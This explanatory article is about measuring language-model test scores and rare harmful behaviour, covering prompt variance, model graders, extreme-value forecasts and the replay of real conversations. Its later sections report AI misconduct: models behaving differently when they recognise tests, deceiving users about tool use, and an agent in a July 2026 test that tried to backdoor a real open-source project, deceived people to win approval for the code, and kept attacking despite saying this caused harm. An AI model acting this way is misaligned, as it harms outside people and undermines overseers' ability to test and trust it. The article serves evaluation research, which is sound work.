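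The mileage is also too small to compare fatality rates, as Waymo acknowledges. In at least one fatal crash, described in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Even if this were the only death, the upper 95 percent bound on the fatality rate would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the national human rate of 1.09. The fleet would have to reach 435 million miles without another death to bring the bound down to the human rate, and the calculation would still assume that every software version has the same fatality risk.

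## Language-model test scores across prompts, repeats and question variants

A language model's test score often changes when a developer rewords the instructions, even though the model and the questions are the same. Developers can check for this quickly, because they can ask a model 10,000 questions in an afternoon and then repeat them with the new wording.

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice. A test condition here is anything that can change the score, apart from the questions themselves. Conditions include the wording of the instructions, the answer format (a letter, a number, a full sentence), any worked examples in the prompt, and the random choices in a particular run. They also include the grader, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or another model. If the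 model works as an agent, the conditions include the harness, which is the software that gives it tools and returns their results. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Splitting the variance of a score

Educational testers have a similar problem, because a pupil's essay mark depends on the topic, the examiner and the day as well as on the pupil. Their generalizability theory splits the variance of a mark into a part for each source. For a language model, write the result of one try at question i in format f as

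score = overall mean + question effect + format effect + question-by-format effect + repeat effect.

The question-by-format effect allows a format to help on some questions and hurt on others. If the effects are independent, the average over n questions, F formats and R repeats has variance

σ_q²/n + σ_f²/F + σ_qf²/(nF) + σ_r²/(nFR).

The second term does not depend on the number of questions. If scores vary across formats with a standard deviation of 4 points, a test with one format has that uncertainty however many questions it includes. Averaging over 20 formats reduces it to 4/√20, or about 0.9 points.

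Suppose the other standard deviations are 30 points for questions, 10 for the question-by-format effect and 17 for repeats, which is plausible for a model with about 85 percent accuracy.

| Design | Answers needed | Standard deviation of the score, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one format, one try | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 questions, one format, ten tries | 10,000 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 questions, one format, one try | 10,000 | 4.0 |
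| 1,000 questions, each in one of 20 formats | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 questions, each in all 20 formats | 20,000 | 1.3 |

The fourth design requires no more testing than the first. The developer randomly assigns 50 questions to each format, which removes most of the uncertainty due to format.

These figures describe the average over formats. For a customer who will use one unknown format, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 + 1/20), or 4.1 points, because one format can differ from the average just as a new hospital can differ from the average hospital. A customer who knows the format should test in that one. A developer who tries 20 formats and publishes the best result would gain about 7.5 points on average by luck.

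Repeating each question reduces the error of a test score less than people expect. If differences between questions account for a share ρ of the variance between single answers, averaging K tries per question multiplies the score's variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured ρ at between 0.59 and 0.95 for different models on a coding test. Even unlimited repeats would therefore reduce the standard error by only 3 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

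Developers sometimes remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For example, if a model's probability of answering true-or-false questions correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of a single answer's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when that probability was above one half and always fails when it was below. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

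### Questions that share a source text

Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so the questions are not independent. Clustered standard errors allow for this. The analyst subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up these deviations within each passage, and calculates

standard error = √( sum over passages of (total deviation)² ) / n.

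Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions each, and a model answers every question correctly on eight passages and incorrectly on two. Its score is 80 percent. The ordinary formula for 100 independent questions gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. Deviations from the mean score add up to 2 on each of the eight good passages and −8 on each of the two bad ones, so the clustered standard error is √(8 × 4 + 2 × 64)/100, or 12.6 points, the same as for ten independent questions.

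Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on real tests, with and without allowing for related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for them raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it barely changed.

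### Has prompt sensitivity shrunk?

Early results showed that changing the prompt could greatly change a model's score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could move accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) gives another example, in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

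Much of this variation came from the graders. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt formats for each. The usual automatic methods compare the probabilities of the permitted answers or search the reply for an exact string, so they can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the formats, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives a range of 17 points for these judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a slip for 1.7.)

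On mathematics problems, a matching rule that recognised equivalent expressions ranked the models about as consistently across formats as a model judge did.

An average score can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each set under each format. For 73 percent of the questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 formats, which they take as evidence that formats matter little. But for 27 percent, at least one format changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and on difficult graduate-level science questions the figure was 48 percent. These changes largely cancel in the average, but they can still affect whether a user who asks a question once gets a right answer.

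*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the variance components on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent over four prompt wordings, which suggests a standard deviation between wordings of about 0.7 points, far below the 4 points in the example above. Wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the overall score, compared with about 80 percent for the questions.

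The result depends on which prompts count as equivalent. A fifth wording didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off replies wrong, the share due to prompts would have been 70 percent. The exclusion is right for measuring what the models know, but real users write prompts like the fifth one.

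Other recent evidence is mixed. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites studies that link larger models and more fine-tuning to lower sensitivity. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources. But *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes research in which even strong models did much worse on their worst prompts, which were hard to predict. Messing cites a 2026 study, BrittleBench, in which changes that preserved a question's meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance.

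For agents, the harness may now matter more than the wording. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with six harnesses. Changing the harness raised some models' scores and lowered others', with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This alone gives the difference between two models in a single harness an uncertainty of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. The public leaderboard's error ranges reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the ranges also included the effects of the harness and the choice of tasks, no pair was clearly separate. The wider ranges are relevant to a buyer who will use a different harness, but not to one who will use the leaderboard's own.

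Average scores have therefore become less sensitive to wording, at least when the prompt specifies the answer format and the grader accepts any correct phrasing. The old and new results come from different models, tests and graders, so comparing them cannot establish how much of the improvement is due to better models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) says the remaining sensitivity has shifted from the choice and order of examples in GPT-3's prompts to output formats, tools and agent settings.

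### Humanity's First Exam

The changes in individual answers matter most to people who want a model to do a simple task correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 study for Google, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested this kind of reliability with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

The team used widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models to identify 23 basic skills, then wrote new questions that each needed only one skill. Reviewers had to consider each question easy to explain, solvable by common sense or perception, and shocking for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The models, tested in May and June 2026, were two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In all, 321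 questions passed.

The final exam uses 136 families of four prompts. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family contains one question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

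The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but earned credit for only 85.8 percent of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8 percent of prompts correctly on a single try and earning credit for 92.4 percent of families. Claude Fable 5.2 earned credit for 73.7 percent of families, and the weakest model for 18.6 percent. The families are the independent units, so the standard error of Astra's 92.4 percent is about 2.3 points.

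How far a consistency score falls below the single-try score depends on how the errors are spread across questions. The table compares three imaginary models that each answer correctly 97 percent of the time. For simplicity, each family is one question that the model tries repeatedly.

| Where the errors fall | All of 5 tries right, percent | All of 16 tries right, percent | At least 1 of 4 tries right, percent |
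|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent of tries on every question, independently | 86 | 61 | 100 |
| 30 percent of tries on a tenth of the questions | 92 | 90 | 99.9 |
| Every try on 3 percent of the questions | 97 | 97 | 97 |

The 86 percent for five independent tries matches the exam's result only by coincidence, because the exam requires 16 correct answers. If Astra's errors were independent, it would get about 70 percent of families completely right. It actually gets 92.4 percent completely right, so its errors are concentrated in a few families. They are not completely concentrated, because each of the five best models solved every family at least once.

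The two scores also imply that when Astra makes any errors in a family, it gets about 4.6 of the 16 answers wrong on average. It gets 2.2 percent of all answers wrong, or 0.35 per family, and 7.6 percent of families contain an error, which gives 0.35/0.076, or 4.6. A user can reduce scattered errors like these by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help with a question that a model always gets wrong. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of 100 common-sense questions, included three that all eight models failed in every run.

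Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the exam's remaining errors to visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on images than on text. A company that uses a model only for text can therefore expect a lower error rate than the exam's overall rate.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Including only questions that some model had failed can make models look less reliable than they are, by an amount that depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. Suppose each of the five screening models has an independent 3 percent chance of error on each try at every question. In 20 tries, 46 percent of questions would produce at least one error by chance. These questions are no harder than the rest, so models would still have an error rate of 3 percent on an exam made of them.

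Now suppose all five models err only on the same tenth of the questions, and get those wrong on 30 percent of tries. Only those questions can pass the screening, so the error rate on the exam would be 30 percent, ten times the rate on all the questions written. The results for Astra suggest that real models are closer to this second case. If so, an error rate of 2 to 4 percent on the exam probably overestimates the rate on ordinary easy questions.

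Question selection also raised the human score, because it dropped questions that people found difficult. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had answered each original question correctly, and that the raters were right 90.8 percent of the time. The best models still had higher single-try scores.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, had a stricter rule. Its organisers rejected every question that the screening models could answer, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed, and experts cut these to 2,500. The best model scored 8.3 percent at the launch in January 2025, and by February 2026 the record was 48.4 percent. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the low initial scores partly to the screening. The later rise reflects real progress, but a new model with the same ability as the screening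 models would also have scored higher than them if it made different mistakes.

### Bias in model graders

Using a model as the grader solves the problem of rigid matching but introduces other errors. These errors are small on short factual answers, and people who checked the model's verdicts for Hua and colleagues closely agreed with those verdicts. Grading is harder when there is no single correct answer. Messing had three models judge whether 141 replies to risky requests were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 73 percent of the variance in the overall score, while the wording of the grading prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Most of the disagreement concerned a small number of borderline replies.

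More questions do not remove a judge's preference for particular models. Let σ_s² be the variance between the models' true average scores, and σ_sj² the variance that arises because judges favour different models. With one judge and unlimited questions, the share of variance that reflects real differences can rise only to

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²).

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgments. On the popular test MT-Bench, it was 0.80 when six current judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, and 0.60 when the panel also included three others, one of them deliberately weak. When judges compared two replies directly, the ceiling rose to 0.99. However, a reply won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Testers can cancel this bias by showing every pair in both orders.

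Averaging marks from several judges reduces the effect of differences between them on the score. Messing found that averaging the marks from three judges and five grading prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 percent on 4,676 comparisons of chatbot replies. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long replies.

A small sample of human labels can correct a shared bias through prediction-powered inference, the same method a hospital can use with a few labelled slides. The tester takes the average model grade and adds the average difference, human grade minus model grade, on the labelled answers. Suppose a model grader marks 82 percent of 10,000 answers correct. People check a random 200 and find that the grader accepted 14 wrong answers and rejected 4 right ones. The correction is (4 − 14)/200, or −5 points, which lowers the score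 to 77 percent. The standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 for the 200 human labels alone, so adding the model grades reduces it as much as nearly 200 more human labels would.

As with the slides, the 200 answers have to be a random sample. Each model also needs its own sample, because a grader may be more lenient towards one model than another. A correction estimated on last year's model is valid for this year's only if the grader makes the same errors on both.

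The correction also treats the human grades as correct. That is reasonable for short answers, but *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of computing education in which 28 graders using the same marking scheme hardly agreed, and were inconsistent when re-marking the same work. More labels and several graders per answer will reduce the error from random disagreement, but the corrected score will still contain any bias the graders share.

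## Rare harmful behaviour of language models after deployment

A test with a few thousand prompts can measure an error rate of a few percent, but it can easily miss a harmful reply that occurs once in 100,000 uses. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 0.1 percent on the failure rate. A model at that bound would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, and popular models answer billions of queries a day. The bound holds only if the test prompts resemble those the model receives after deployment.

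Testing for fatal car crashes has the same problem of scale. But a crash either happens or doesn't, while the developers of a language model can also measure how close the model came to giving a harmful reply.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The same query may produce a harmless reply 9,999 times and a harmful one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability, p. Testers can estimate p by sending the query many times. They can also calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

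The method converts p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many scores follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. The share S of scores above a high level ψ is then

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ−μ)/β),

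where μ and β set the position and spread of the curve. The logarithm of S is therefore a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a = −1/β. The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, and converting it back gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a and p(n) = exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

Suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

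| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, percent |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5 |

Even if the line is exactly right, the highest of n scores exceeds Q(n) about 63 percent of the time, so the forecast is not an upper bound. With only ten scores, the slope has a standard error of roughly 30 percent, so the last figure in the table could easily be from 2 to 16 percent.

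Harm can also come from many queries that each carry a small risk. The probability of at least one harmful reply to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 50,000, this comes to 86 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table shows their average errors converted to factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

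| Quantity forecast | Error with the ten highest scores | Error with a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Probability of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |

The extreme-value method is much better than the baseline, but its forecasts are still typically off by a factor of 50, which is a large error. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even forecasts that were off by a large factor had small absolute errors. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline,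 which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller test, the team sampled 100 or 500 full replies to each query and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The typical error fell to a factor of 1.5. This test is closer to real use, but it covered only 10,000 queries per substance and left out substances for which a test query already succeeded at least half the time.

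Jones and colleagues took all their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study shifts between the two. A new kind of query could make the fit inaccurate. Suppose one real query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that is far more likely to produce harm. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores carry no information about a group that will appear 100 times in a million uses. Attackers cause a similar problem when they keep rewording the queries that come closest to working. A new model version or a new tool changes the elicitation probabilities, so the tester has to measure them again.

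### When the model recognises a test

A forecast can be wrong even for identical requests if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Let t be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, and u the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Let h₁ be its rate of harmful behaviour when it believes it is in a test, and h₀ its rate otherwise. If nothing else differs, the estimation bias is

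test rate − real rate = (t − u)(h₁ − h₀).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 cases it classifies as real use, and in one of every 100,000 it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99 percent of test cases and 5 percent of real cases as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is about 2 per 100,000, while the real rate is about 95. A larger test does not reduce this bias, because neither rate depends on the number of test cases.

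In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the recognition of tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each complete transcript and classified it as real use or a test. An automatic monitor checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). A second monitor checked for reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

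| Setting | Classified as a test, percent | Reasoning mentions an alignment test, percent | Reasoning about oversight, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

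Williams and colleagues note that these results resemble those of two 2025 studies, by Joe Needham and colleagues and by Bronson Schoen and colleagues. The first column probably overstates the problem, because the classifier relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, and a model that could spot a test when asked may not do so while working. The second column may understate it, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. For the scheming tests, t could therefore be from about 27 to 100 percent. In the example above, lowering t from 99 to 27 percent would raise the measured rate from 2 to 73 per 100,000, close to the real rate of 95.

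A model's recognition that it is being tested biases a result only if it changes the model's behaviour, and OpenAI says that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The bias can also make a model seem more harmful than it would be in deployment, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things that it would avoid if it treated the people involved as real.

### Replaying real conversations

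Williams and colleagues reuse real conversations, which removes most signs that the model is being tested. They take ChatGPT conversations from users who permit this, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automatic grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks its replies to users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

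The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although it had improved the procedure after the model's release. One comparison was between replay and a common kind of safety test, which uses prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

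Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked almost as well as replay. Replay's forecast was better in 11 of the 20 categories and worse in 9, and its average score was no better. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, where a forecast is most useful. The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates (on a logarithmic scale) is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

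The worst forecast was for replies in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and 35.2 occurred, 21 times as many. To find the cause of such errors, the team later replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and split each error into two factors:

forecast / observed rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / observed rate).

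The first factor measures the change in what users ask, and the second measures flaws in the replay, such as tools that respond differently. Replay flaws caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the replay but cannot control what users ask.

Replay has other limits. The same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, so any misbehaviour it misses is absent from both. The study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75 with recent private data.

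Rare failures remain difficult to find. A million replayed conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation. Suppose all such failures occur on one topic, which comes up in one conversation in 1,000. The failure rate on that topic is then one in 10,000, so 100,000 replays on it would produce about ten failures, and dividing their rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate. If half of the failures occurred on topics nobody thought to check, the estimate would be half the true rate.

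Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. For coding tasks inside OpenAI, the team gave a language model access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, and had it imitate the tools' responses. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the imitating model lacked the code and records, the rate was 11.6 percent.

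### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. The agent's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network. After the intended methods failed, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and deceived people to win approval for the code, but the project's maintainer refused.

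Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports 19 actions by two models in 122 runs. AISI warns against counting these as independent events, because one agent took most of them.

AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026, and Anthropic released its own assessment on the same day. Both organisations replayed the incident under changed conditions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. During a long task, software periodically condenses the agent's past work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The AISI team took the summary from just before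 the agent submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue from the edited version. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions. The figures for Anthropic's replays come from Infobae.

| Change of condition | Effect on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| AISI: 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the test | None; it continued the attack in all 25 runs |
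| AISI: the same clarifications plus an explicit instruction not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Anthropic: a warning about harm to real people, before the attack began | It started the attack in 13 percent of replays instead of 83 |
| Anthropic: evidence that the developers were real, after the attack began | It stopped in 5 percent of replays instead of 2 |

Timing probably explains why the warning worked in Anthropic's replays while AISI's clarifications did not. Anthropic's warning came before the attack began, whereas AISI's clarifications came after the agent had prepared the code. An explicit prohibition worked even at that late stage, though the observed rate of 3 in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28 percent.

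The model's answers about the attack did not match its behaviour. With more than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked just as often when it resumed the work. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that this would cause harm. For some of them, the gap between answers and behaviour nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing an agent at work. The same weakness affects part of the study by Jones and colleagues, who forecast harmful choices by AI assistants from multiple-choice answers.

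All these replays start from one incident, so they are weak evidence about new situations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore ran eight models through 100 different simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in at most 1 percent of runs.

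Two of these four, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never attempted delivery. For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of attempts of 1 percent if its 300 runs were independent, and 3 percent if the 100 exercises are the independent units. Both bounds apply only to similar exercises, and they could be too low if the model recognised the exercises as tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, so it could attack more often where attacks are easier.

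The high rates are also harder to interpret when a model believes it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools' responses were fake, and it might behave better with real responses. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing harmful behaviour for this reason. Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated during the incident, and OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76 percent of its real internal traffic.

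The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's exercises, Astra attempted the attack more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because AISI's exercises began after several failed attempts at a difficult security task, a situation that is rare in everyday coding. Companies choosing an agent should give more weight to OpenAI's result for routine programming and to AISI's for security testing.
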